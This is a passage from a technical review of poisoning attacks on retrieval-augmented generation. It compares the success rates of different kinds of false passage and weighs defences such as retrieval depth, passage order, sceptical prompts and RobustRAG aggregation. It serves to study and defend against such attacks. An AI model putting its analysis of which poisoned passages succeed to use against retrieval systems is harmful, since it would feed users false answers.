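| 10 | 10% | 93 | 86 |
| 20 | 5% | 93 | 83 |

At k = 20 the poisoned share is only 5%, yet both models still gave the attacker's answer to more than four questions in five. It is tempting to read more into the table, such as that Mistral gets worse with depth and Llama gets slightly better. Each figure comes from 100 questions, though, and the standard error of a proportion P measured on n questions is

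$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

For P = 0.87 and n = 100, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6.6 points either way. The margin is larger for the difference between two independent figures because both uncertainties contribute. Mistral's rise from 87% to 93% is 6 points with a margin of about 8, and Llama's fall from its peak of 90% to 83% is 7 points with a margin of about 9, so neither is distinguishable from no change.

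This calculation is somewhat too cautious, because the same 100 questions appear at every depth. A paired test would use only the questions whose outcome changed. Mistral's rise would be significant at the usual 5% level if six questions had switched to the attacker's answer and none had switched back, but not if seven had switched to it and one had switched back. Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report these counts. Comparing the highest and lowest of five figures also makes a chance difference more likely.

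The table rules out a large benefit from retrieving more passages, at least for this attack. From k = 1 to k = 20, Llama's rate fell by 3 points with a margin of error of 10, so the true fall could be as large as 13 points but not 30. For Mistral, a fall of more than about 2 points is unlikely.

The same result is unlikely to hold for every poisoned passage. The denial explains why some sources give 23 episodes, so the generator already has an explanation for any other passage that does. In the AuthChain experiment, correct documents nearly neutralised a plain false document for GPT-4o but did much less against one with an invented endorsement. Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested depth on only two small open models, both among the most susceptible to the denial.

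### Helpful, harmful and adversarial health documents

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) varied the supporting evidence directly in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other remedies, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The questions came from the 2020 and 2021 editions of a health misinformation track at TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. Human assessors for the track had judged real web documents for correctness and credibility.

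The helpful documents agree with the medical consensus and act as supporting passages. The harmful documents contradict it, but they count as clean passages because no attacker planted them. Language models wrote the adversarial documents by six methods, ranging from rewording a harmful page to inventing a misleading text from scratch. The invented texts, which the paper calls Liar documents, did the most damage.

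Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each response took the correct position. A second judge agreed with it closely. With one document and a neutrally worded question, GPT-4.1 took the correct position in the following percentages of responses:

| Document | COVID-19 questions | Other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Helpful | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Harmful | 70.3 | 37.7 |
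| Reworded harmful page | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Helpful page with its facts inverted | 78.8 | 34.5 |
| Liar | 19.2 | 4.4 |

GPT-4.1 resisted false documents about COVID-19 much better than those about other remedies, even though its accuracy without documents was about the same for both. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because models had seen a lot of pandemic misinformation and its corrections in training. But the COVID-19 documents were news articles and the others were general web pages, so the false COVID-19 documents may also have been less convincing.

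They then combined documents. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 received a helpful document and a false one. In another, it received ten segments, eight of one kind and two of the other. For Liar documents and the non-COVID questions, with the question worded in favour of the correct answer, the results line up as follows:

| Liar passages | Helpful passages | Poisoned share | Correct responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
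| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 39.1 or 45.0, depending on order |
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 100 |

The last two rows suggest that the number of poisoned passages doesn't determine accuracy. That number doubled from one to two, yet accuracy rose to 100% because the number of helpful passages rose from one to eight. The table doesn't show that the poisoned share determines accuracy either, since every passage that lowered the share also supported the correct answer, and no row lowered it with distractors alone.

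Adding one helpful document raised accuracy from 1.7% to about 42%, but GPT-4.1 had reached 92.5% with no documents. For these questions, retrieving a balanced mix of helpful and poisoned documents was much worse than retrieving nothing.

The figures for ten segments are consistent with a sample of only 23 questions. If so, 4.4% is a single correct response, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy just below 90%. The more numerous kind of segment always came first in the prompt, which could have affected the results, although order had little effect in the experiment with pairs.

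The paper reports inconsistent baselines for the COVID-19 questions, so the size of the benefit is unclear. With adversarial documents modelled on harmful pages about the same question, adding a helpful document raised accuracy to 68.3% or 76.7%, depending on order. The baseline for neutral wording is 54.9% in the text but 39.9% in the table, where wording that favours the correct answer has a baseline of 55.0%. Either the gain was larger than the text states, or the text mislabels the favourable wording as neutral.

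Amirshahi and colleagues also let a reranker choose the ten segments from all the documents together. Between 92% and 94% of the chosen segments were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 24.9% of the COVID-19 questions and 13.0% of the others correctly with neutral wording. They take this as evidence that retrieval is the main bottleneck. However, the collection contained six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and 77% to 79% of all documents were adversarial before reranking. The reranker increased the adversarial share, but a real attacker would rarely start with one so high.

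### How the user asks

The health study also varied the user's assumptions. Each question had a neutral version, one that presupposed the correct answer and one that presupposed the wrong answer. For an effective treatment, the user might say that a doctor had recommended it and ask how it works, or might say they had heard of it and didn't believe it. These are GPT-4.1's percentages of correct responses on the non-COVID questions:

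| Documents supplied | User presupposes correct answer | Neutral | User presupposes wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| One helpful | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
| One harmful | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
| One Liar | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Ten segments chosen by the reranker | 17.3 | 13.0 | 4.3 |

Without documents, a misleading question lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 22 points compared with a neutral one, but with a helpful document the drop was only 5 points. A supporting passage can thus protect against a user's mistaken belief as well as against poison. With a Liar document, accuracy was already near zero, so a misleading question could not lower it much further.

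Amirshahi and colleagues report that, across models and datasets, accuracy was highest when the user presupposed the correct answer and lowest when the user presupposed the wrong one. Their tables show this as a general tendency, with exceptions. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was given reworded harmful pages on the non-COVID questions, it was correct 57.7% of the time when the user was right and 61.2% when the user was wrong. One prompt template also mentions a doctor and asks for an explanation, while the other expresses doubt and asks for agreement, so the effect of the user's belief can't be separated from the effect of mentioning a doctor.

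### When greater depth helps and when it hurts

The experiments above mostly fix exposure by placing the poisoned passage in the prompt. In a working system, greater depth also gives the retriever more chances to return it. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine, assuming that the system never gives the attacker's answer without a poisoned passage:

| Setting | Exposure | Susceptibility | Attack success rate |
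|---|---|---|---|
| Original depth | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Greater depth, only distractors added | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Greater depth, supporting passages added | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the extra passages are useless, the attacker gains 14 points from the extra exposure. If they support the correct answer often enough to cut susceptibility to 0.50, the attacker loses 2 points. The break-even susceptibility is 0.42/0.80, or 0.525. For greater depth to lower attack success, the ratio of new to old susceptibility must be smaller than the ratio of old to new exposure:

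$$\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{old}}}<\frac{E_{\text{old}}}{E_{\text{new}}}$$

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their different starting conditions. Su et al. and Zhurekbay et al. both held exposure at 100%, with one poisoned passage in every context, and added whatever the retriever ranked next. Retrieving more passages therefore could not increase exposure, and the added passages seldom helped much, so depth appeared to have little effect.

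Studies that plant several passages and begin with a small k tend to find that retrieving more passages weakens the attack. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, for example, a larger k gave the generator its first clean passages, while its exposure to poisoned ones could hardly rise. *DisarmRAG* (2025), which tests an attack that also tampers with the retriever, likewise reports that attack success generally fell as k grew. But when k was twice the number of planted passages, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on GPT-4o mini and more than 60% on Qwen-Max. The paper puts the Qwen-Max figure at 2.5 times the rate of the attacks it used for comparison, which implies about 24% for those. Retrieving more passages evidently protects much better against some attacks than others.

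*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that extra benign documents may dilute or override the poison. It tests a detector on sets of 5, 10 and 20 documents, each containing five poisoned ones. The effect is plausible when the starting set is entirely poisoned, as it is here, but the experiment measured detection, not attack success.

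Retrieving more passages is most likely to hurt when a poisoned passage often ranks just outside the top k and the collection has little else on the subject. In a regression, Pereira and colleagues found that depth clearly raised exposure but had no comparably large average effect on attack success. However, they note that attack success often did rise with depth when the retriever was weak. Their generators also declined to answer 5.4 points less often with five passages than with two, so more passages may make a generator more likely to answer without giving it better information.

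Exposure misses another harm of raising k because it measures only whether at least one poisoned passage was retrieved. In Contriever's list for the Chicago Fire question, exposure has already reached its maximum at k = 5, but raising k to 10 adds two more statements that season 4 has 24 episodes and no passage that gives 23.

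## Do the order of passages and the wording of the prompt matter?

Two systems that retrieve the same five passages about Chicago Fire can answer differently if one lists the poisoned passage first and the other lists it last, or if only one prompt tells the model to be sceptical of the passages. Order matters most when two passages directly contradict each other. The instruction often matters more than order, at least with a capable model. Telling GPT-5.2 to be sceptical cut the success rate of explicit denials on Natural Questions from 69% to 19%.

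### From a list of passages to one prompt

The generator receives a single text, so the system has to put the passages in some order. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, put the question after the passages and gave each passage the title and section name of its Wikipedia article. When the question comes last, keeping the retriever's order puts the best match first, farthest from the question, while reversing the order puts it right next to the question.

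Position could matter because most generators process text from left to right, so the model can take the first passage into account when it reads the second, but not the reverse. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) tested this idea by training models to recall lists. A recurrent network, which also works from left to right, recalled the first items almost perfectly and usually began with them. T5, whose encoder processes the whole list at once, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. The paper links better recall of the last items to training data in which the model mostly needs recent text.

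### Early and recent measurements

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues varied the position of the one passage containing the answer among passages that didn't contain it. Models used that passage best when it was near the beginning or end of the prompt, so plotting accuracy against position gives a U-shaped curve.

The effect of passage position differs among newer models. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were 5.2 to 7.4 points more accurate on Natural Questions with the evidence first than with it last. Nelson Liu and colleagues had found that Llama 2 7B did better with the evidence at the end. Cuconasu and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy formed a shallow U across five positions (80.8%, 79.0%, 79.2%, 79.9% and 82.7%). The Llama 3 models' accuracy varied less, possibly because their developers had trained them to reduce this well-known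 weakness. A model's prior knowledge may also matter, since the smaller models depended more on position when the questions concerned obscure subjects.

The wording around the evidence changes the result too. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Gemma 4 favoured the first of two conflicting documents in all ten conditions. The preference ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats, equivalent to multiplying a ratio of probabilities by about 1.2 to 2.4. Wording changes as slight as replacing "is" with "represents" produced this spread, while the disagreement between the documents stayed the same. A single measurement of a model's position bias is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave under another developer's template.

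### Can a developer gain anything by reordering?

Cuconasu and colleagues compared several orders for the top five passages from a dense retriever with a reranker. The "favoured places" order puts the highest-ranked passages where a supporting passage had helped that model most in the controlled test. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three datasets with 500 questions each:

| Generator | Retriever's order | Reversed | Random | Favoured places |
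|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

No order differed significantly from random shuffling. This is because strong distractors also rank high, so moving the top-ranked passages to the favoured positions moves the worst distractors there too, where they do more damage. With Qwen, a strong distractor had a distracting effect of 36–44% at either end of the list and 28–34% in the middle.

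These sets contained no poisoned passages, but the same reasoning suggests that such a rule would be risky under attack, because an attacker writes a passage to rank high. The retriever's own order gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for the lowest, with all four models. The gaps are too small to justify redesigning a system, but they suggest that a developer loses no accuracy by shuffling the passages.

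### One poisoned passage in five places

Zhurekbay and colleagues placed their explicit denial at each position among four clean retrieved passages. The attack success rates on 100 questions from Natural Questions, in percent, were:

| Position of the poisoned passage | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 93 | 92 |
| 2 | 93 | 89 |
| 3 | 94 | 89 |
| 4 | 95 | 90 |
| 5 (last) | 93 | 93 |

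Llama's rates form a slight U shape across positions, but the differences are too small to be meaningful at this sample size. The margin of error for the difference between two rates near 93% is about ±7 points, assuming independent samples. The results make a 20-point position effect very unlikely but don't rule out a 5-point one.

Moving the passage changed the results by about as much as they varied between two of the paper's own tests. In the depth test, the same attack with the same number of passages succeeded on 89% of questions with Mistral and 88% with Llama. Both figures are lower than the rates at all five positions, so position can't explain the gap. Some other difference between the tests caused it, perhaps the choice of clean passages or randomness in the generator's output.

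The high rates also limit what the test can show, because a better position could add at most 7 points to a 93% success rate. The denial also addresses the competing answer in its own text, so it may depend unusually little on the surrounding passages. In the earlier ablation, moving the denial to the end of the passage lowered success by about 12 points, so order within the passage mattered even though the passage's position in the prompt didn't.

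### Where order changes the answer

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open models two web pages about the same health question, one correct and one incorrect, and then swapped them. The 920 yes-or-no questions come from the same series of health misinformation tracks that Amirshahi and colleagues used, and again nobody planted the incorrect pages. Accuracy in percent was:

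| Generator | No documents | Correct page first | Incorrect page first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Meditron3 8B | 83.4 | 78.5 | 71.3 |
| Phi-4 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.3 | 86.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5 | 91.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 |

Every model did better with the correct page first, by 11.1 points on average. The pair of pages helped Phi-4 and the two Qwen3 models when the correct page came first and hurt them when it came second. The average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy was also wider with the incorrect page first, at 16.8 points compared with 8.4.

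Swapping the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders because its changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out. Even at the lower end of that range, it must have switched from right to wrong on at least 6.7% of questions and from wrong to right on at least 4.6%.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found the same preference for early evidence in larger groups of documents. Its dataset has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with about nine documents each, and the first few documents disproportionately influenced the answer.

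The position of a poisoned passage can also affect whether the attack succeeds. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) moved a single passage containing a plain false assertion from the top of the list to the middle. When the passage did not begin with a copy of the question, its average success rate across three datasets fell from 59.3% to about 50%. The largest drop was on MS-MARCO, from 51% to around 35%. *Joint-GCG* (2025) likewise reports that attack success was higher when the poisoned document was nearer the top of the list.

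Several differences could explain why Zhurekbay and colleagues saw no such effect. Han and colleagues always supplied a passage for each side, so swapping them changed which answer the model read first. Zhurekbay and colleagues used whatever clean passages the retriever returned, which may not have included the correct answer for every question. When the correct answer was missing, the attacker's answer came first regardless of where the poisoned passage was placed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the GRADA test also surrounded one poisoned passage with ordinary retrieved text. But its plain assertions succeeded only a little more than half the time, which left many close cases that position could decide. A test that moved both a plain assertion and a denial around the same supporting passage would distinguish between these explanations.

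### Telling the model to doubt its passages

Developers can control the prompt's wording more easily than the effect of passage order. A sceptical prompt tells the model to judge the passages and use its own knowledge where they seem wrong. Su and colleagues compared this with an ordinary prompt and with a trusting one, which told the model to follow the passages over its own judgement.

The sceptical prompt added a warning and two extra options to the usual three. Both extra options stated that the context was wrong, then one gave the correct answer and the other gave the attacker's. Some of the effect may come from these options.

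With only two possible answers, every wrong answer was the attacker's, so the published recall and abstention figures show how often each model gave it. These are percentages for one poisoned passage on Natural Questions:

| Model | Correct, ordinary | Correct, sceptical | Attacker's, ordinary | Attacker's, sceptical | Attacker's, trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48 | 37 | 48 | 63 | 66 |
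| GPT-4 | 33 | 79 | 53 | 21 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 86 | 36 | 14 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 44 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49 | 65 | 43 | 35 | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 87 | 16 | 12 | 77 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave far fewer wrong answers when told to be sceptical. Claude also improved a lot, but mostly by replacing refusals with correct answers. It declined to answer 35% of the questions under the ordinary prompt and only 1% under the sceptical one. Llama 3 8B also declined less often, but some of its extra answers were wrong. Its F1 score rose from 37.4 to 44.0 even though it gave the attacker's answer slightly more often.

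GPT-3.5 got clearly worse, and its F1 score on HotpotQA also fell from 38.1 to 25.0. A weaker model has less reliable knowledge to fall back on, and it may also struggle with the more complicated list of options.

The pattern held in mixed sets. With five planted passages per question and ten retrieved by Contriever, the sceptical prompt raised F1 from 44.9 to 70.0 for GPT-4 and from 67.7 to 83.0 for GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 fell from 40.8 to 39.2. All of these scores were still lower than those of the same models with no passages.

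A prompt to reason step by step doesn't tell the model to doubt the passages, and in Naphade's experiments it changed the average probability of a "yes" by less than half a percentage point, though shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Asking the model which passage swayed it isn't reliable either. Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the most influential document for only 26% of 200 questions.

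### The InstructRAG results

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a defence that they call InstructRAG and describe as sceptical instructions in the prompt. The original InstructRAG, by Wei, Chen and Meng, involves more. Su and colleagues summarise it as teaching a model to cope with misleading passages through rationales, which are explanations the model itself has written. The results below are therefore best read as a test of sceptical instructions, and the original method might do better or worse.

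The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions, in percent, without and then with the instructions:

| Model | Plain assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Explicit denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68 → 61 | 87 → 83 | 77 → 74 | 89 → 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 → 39 | 83 → 65 | 66 → 60 | 88 → 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 → 21 | 73 → 45 | 79 → 41 | 84 → 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 → 17 | 65 → 16 | 83 → 24 | 79 → 18 |
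| GPT-5.2 | 55 → 14 | 60 → 13 | 82 → 20 | 69 → 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 → 19 | 48 → 13 | 60 → 16 | 60 → 28 |

Mistral's drops are within the margin of error for 100 questions. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheaper models, responded about as strongly as GPT-5.2, so price is a poor guide to whether the instructions will work. The instructions also worked less well on some questions, and on HotpotQA claimed updates still succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 45% against GPT-5-mini.

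The defence tests left out GPT-5.5, the model on which claimed updates had the largest lead over other attacks. They also measured only attack success, using string matching, so a refusal counts in the defence's favour and a response that mentions the false answer in order to reject it counts against the defence.

### Dates, source labels and delimiters

A system can also give the model information about each passage, such as its date or publisher. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested such cues where a written source contradicted a numerical one. Models followed the more recent source quite reliably, and generally more often when it came later in the prompt. Labels that marked one source as more reliable had a weaker effect. Changing the order affected Gemma the least, while some Qwen3 models were more sensitive to it.

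This ranking is unfortunate for a poisoned collection. An attacker adds the false passage after most of the genuine ones, so an accurate date label may well make it look like the best source. A good reliability label is harder for an attacker to get if the developer assigns it, but models follow reliability labels less. That study did not test either label against a poisoned passage, and its results on conflicts between text and figures may not apply to conflicts between two paragraphs of prose.

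There is less evidence about delimiters, the marks that show where one passage ends and the next begins. In the closest experiment, by Liu, Zhou and Wang, the same words had more influence when split into four records than when kept in one. Boundaries evidently affect how much weight a model gives to a text, but the experiment didn't compare delimiter styles. Clear boundaries can help a model tell retrieved text from the developer's instructions, but they don't show which passage is correct when two disagree about a fact, such as whether a season had 23 episodes or 24.

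### When the passage is right and the model is out of date

Su and colleagues tested whether scepticism lowers performance when the passages are reliable. With a single guiding passage on Natural Questions, GPT-4's F1 score fell from 98.0 to 96.0, GPT-4o's stayed at 98.0, and Claude's rose from 93.8 to 96.5. On HotpotQA, the largest drop was 3 points.

This is reassuring only for facts the models had already learned. The six models did well on the same questions without any passage, so the guiding passage usually agreed with what they had learned. Errors matter most when a correct passage contradicts outdated training data, such as when a new rule has replaced the one the models learned.

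A sceptical instruction could cause many more wrong answers than it prevents. Suppose, for example, that passages contradict the model's memory on 100 questions, and that 90 of them are genuine updates and 10 are poisoned. If the instruction cuts the acceptance of both kinds from 90% to 20%, it prevents 7 wrong answers and causes 63. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart gains from scepticism only when poisoned passages outnumber genuine updates.

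Real models may do better than that by rejecting implausible claims more often than plausible ones. Measuring this would require testing both poisoned passages and true updates under the same instruction. Until a developer has run such a test on their own collection, sceptical prompting is easier to justify for general knowledge that rarely changes than for news or internal documents. Su and colleagues suggest that the trusting prompt can be useful for private collections that the developer trusts, although it raised GPT-4's rate of giving the attacker's answer from 53% to 95% when the passage was poisoned.

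## Does reading each passage separately protect the answer?

Reading passages separately protects the answer well when several clean passages each contain it. The generator answers the question from each passage, or from each small group, and the system combines the answers. A single poisoned passage can change only one of those answers, however persuasive it is. The protection weakens when most clean passages don't answer the question, and it is weakest for questions that no single passage can answer.

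Reading each passage separately, called isolate-then-aggregate, removes one advantage of the explicit denial. If the generator reads the episode guide alone, the denial can't lead it to discount the guide's figure of 23. The generator will probably still give the false answer when it reads the poisoned passage alone, since most models accept a false claim when nothing contradicts it.

### How RobustRAG combines the answers

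Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced the best-known version, RobustRAG. By default it retrieves ten passages and reads each one alone. For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote decides. Free-form answers need something more flexible, because "23" and "There are 23 episodes" are the same answer in different words. The first of two methods, keyword aggregation, works as follows:

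1. The generator answers from each passage, or says "I don't know" if it finds no relevant information.
2. The system discards the abstentions. Call the number of remaining answers n.
3. It extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β), where α and β are settings. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3.
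5. The generator answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

The second method, decoding aggregation, combines the readings while the model writes. It first drops the passages for which "I don't know" has a probability of at least 99%. The generator then predicts the next token separately from each remaining passage, and the system adds up each token's probabilities. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η (zero for short answers), the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

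### A vote among ten passages

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for the Chicago Fire question and the system takes a simple vote. Six passages yield no answer, three yield 23, and the poisoned one yields 24. The correct answer wins by three votes to one. The table varies the mix while keeping k at 10:

| Readings giving 23 | No answer | Poisoned readings giving 24 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
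| 3 | 6 | 1 | 23 wins |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 23 wins |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | tie |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | tie |

The poisoned share is 10% in each of the first three rows, but the attacker's share of the votes rises from a quarter to a half. Passages on eels or the 1871 fire are retrieved but produce no votes, so ten passages may yield only two votes.

The example also assumes that the generator abstains when it should, but Park and Lee found that Llama 2 7B rarely abstained when its passages lacked the answer. Wrong answers do little harm if they all differ, but a distractor can happen to lead the generator to the attacker's answer. One of the clean passages that Contriever returned for this question gives 24 episodes for season 1. If the generator misread it, 24 would have two votes and would beat the answer from a single episode guide.

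RobustRAG's keyword method can keep an answer that loses the vote. With four answers and α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so a keyword that appears once survives. Both 23 and 24 reach the final prompt, in alphabetical order and without their counts, and the generator has to choose between them. Raising α to 0.3 would lift the threshold to 1.2 and remove 24. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds increase robustness but remove more genuine keywords.

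Decoding aggregation keeps more information about how many passages agree. If three passages each give 23 a probability of 0.9 and the poisoned one gives 24 a probability of 1, the totals are 2.7 and 1. With only one supporting passage, the totals would be 0.9 and 1, and 24 would win. The poisoned passage could easily produce the higher probability in practice, because an attacker can state the number more directly than an episode guide does.

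### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within stated limits can push the quality of an answer below a certain level. Let k′ be the number of passages that the attacker can insert into the retrieved set. For each test question, the guaranteed quality τ is the lowest score over every possible choice of those passages:

$$\tau=\min_{P'\in\mathcal{A}(P,k')} M\big(\text{answer from }P',\,a\big)$$

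P is the original retrieved set, 𝒜(P, k′) contains every set the attacker could turn it into, a is the correct answer, and M scores the response. In question answering, M is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over the test questions.

With a majority vote, the k′ inserted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked clean ones, leaving k − k′ clean passages. If the correct answer leads by more than k′ votes among these, the inserted passages can't change the result. In the first example, 23 gets three votes from the nine clean passages and no other answer gets any, so its lead of 3 exceeds k′ = 1 and the answer is certified. With only one supporting passage, the lead is 1, which does not exceed k′, so the answer is not certified.

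For decoding aggregation, the leading token is similarly certain to be chosen only if it is ahead by more than η + k′. For keywords, the procedure sorts the words from the clean answers into those that always pass the threshold, those that never do, and those that the attacker can push over it. It then tries every combination of the last group, up to 15 words, and takes the worst response.

The attacker may know everything about the system, write anything and choose the ranks of the inserted passages. The guarantee nevertheless has limits:

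- It holds only for the stated k′, which is one passage in ten in the main experiments.
- The attacker inserts passages but does not edit the existing ones. Separate certificates cover editing, and they are weaker.
- The generator always picks its most likely token, so its output doesn't vary at random.
- The calculation needs the clean passages and the correct answer. It measures how robust a system is on a test set and can't certify an answer to a new question in use.
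- A response counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also mentions the attacker's.

The keyword certificate also seems to have a gap. A word that only the attacker supplies appears in one answer, so the threshold excludes it only if 0.2n is greater than 1. That requires at least six answers, five of them from clean passages. With fewer, the attacker can put any word into the final prompt, and no finite list covers the possible outcomes. The printed procedure lists only words from the clean answers, so it appears to miss this case. If the experiments followed it exactly, some of the certified figures for keyword aggregation may be too high.

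The table shows accuracy in percent on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, with ten passages and k′ = 1:

| Generator and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, keywords | 69 | 71 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B, decoding | 69 | 62 | 37 |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |

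Certified accuracy ranged from 26% to 37% on Natural Questions and was about 70% on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where a vote is possible.

Measured accuracy under attack was much higher than the certified level. Xiang and colleagues inserted a passage that repeated a false claim ten times. Ordinary RAG with Mistral gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the RealtimeQA questions and was correct on 16%. With keyword aggregation, attack success fell to 15% and accuracy was 72%. The certificate covers the worst possible passage, which attackers may never write. A stronger passage could therefore reduce accuracy below 72%, but not below the certified level.

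Letting the attacker edit an original passage instead of adding one lowered Mistral's certified accuracy with keywords from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions. An attacker who edits can destroy the best supporting passage, whereas an inserted passage pushes out only the lowest-ranked one. Certified accuracy also falls as more passages are poisoned. It reaches zero at five in ten, although in the multiple-choice test it was still above 50% at three.

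Both ordinary and certified accuracy rose as the number of retrieved passages (k) increased from 2 to 20, with smaller gains beyond 10. Retrieving more passages often brought little benefit when they shared a prompt. When passages are read separately, each additional supporting passage adds a vote, and a distractor does no harm as long as the generator abstains.

### RobustRAG against five attacks

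Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG with five retrieved passages, one of them poisoned. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The arrows show the explicit denial without and with RobustRAG, and the ranges cover all five attacks with RobustRAG in place:

| Generator | Natural Questions, denial | All attacks | HotpotQA, denial | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89 → 17 | 16–20 | 94 → 37 | 34–39 |
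| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 → 18 | 13–18 | 89 → 42 | 38–44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 → 12 | 12–16 | 87 → 31 | 31–35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 → 12 | 12–16 | 75 → 26 | 23–29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 → 15 | 15–21 | 77 → 37 | 32–37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60 → 8 | 6–10 | 49 → 10 | 9–17 |

With RobustRAG, the kind of attack made little difference to the success rate. On Natural Questions with Mistral, attack success ranged from 50% for direct injection to 89% for denial without the defense, but all five attacks had success rates within four percentage points of each other with it. Isolation prevents the adversarial passage from influencing the others, and aggregation discards its explanations and invented experts, leaving little except the false answer.

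RobustRAG depended less on the generator's ability than sceptical instructions did. The instructions hardly helped Mistral, whereas RobustRAG brought it almost level with GPT-5.2. On HotpotQA, though, the instructions cut GPT-5.2's denial to 28%, compared with 37% under RobustRAG. They also require only one call to the model.

Five passages are also a hard setting for RobustRAG, since at most four clean passages can contribute answers. If Zhurekbay and colleagues used keyword aggregation with its default thresholds, the filter couldn't have removed anything, because five answers give a threshold of exactly 1. The generator would have had to choose between the correct and the false keyword without their counts. Ten passages might therefore give better results.

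### Questions that need more than one passage

HotpotQA questions combine facts from several documents. For example, to determine whether season 4 of Chicago Fire had more episodes than season 3, the generator needs the season 4 total from one passage and the season 3 total from another. Neither passage answers the question alone, so the generator should abstain on both. A poisoned passage can state the false conclusion in one sentence, and that answer then wins by one vote to none. This probably explains much of the 42% that remained with Llama.

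Scoring may account for some of it too. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and a string match for "no" also matches the "know" in "I don't know". If the attacker's answer was "no" and the scoring accepted partial words, an abstention would count as a successful attack. This error would most affect defences that make the generator abstain more often.

Larger groups let the generator combine neighbouring passages. With groups of three, RobustRAG recovered the seven points that Mistral had lost on RealtimeQA with decoding aggregation. But ten passages then form only four groups, one poisoned passage can spoil a whole group, and certified accuracy falls. Two facts also stay apart if the retriever ranks their passages far from each other. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, but they leave this to future work. (Multi-agent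 debate tackles the same problem by letting separate readers exchange their findings.)

### The cost without an attack

The loss of accuracy on clean passages depends heavily on the generator. On RealtimeQA, Mistral and Llama 2 gained slightly from keyword aggregation, while GPT-3.5 lost nine points. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the keyword version as a baseline for their own method and found a similar split. Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 61% to 67%, but Vicuna 7B's fell from 67% to 48%. Vicuna also lost 14 points on MS-MARCO and 11 on HotpotQA. A developer would have to measure this loss for each model.

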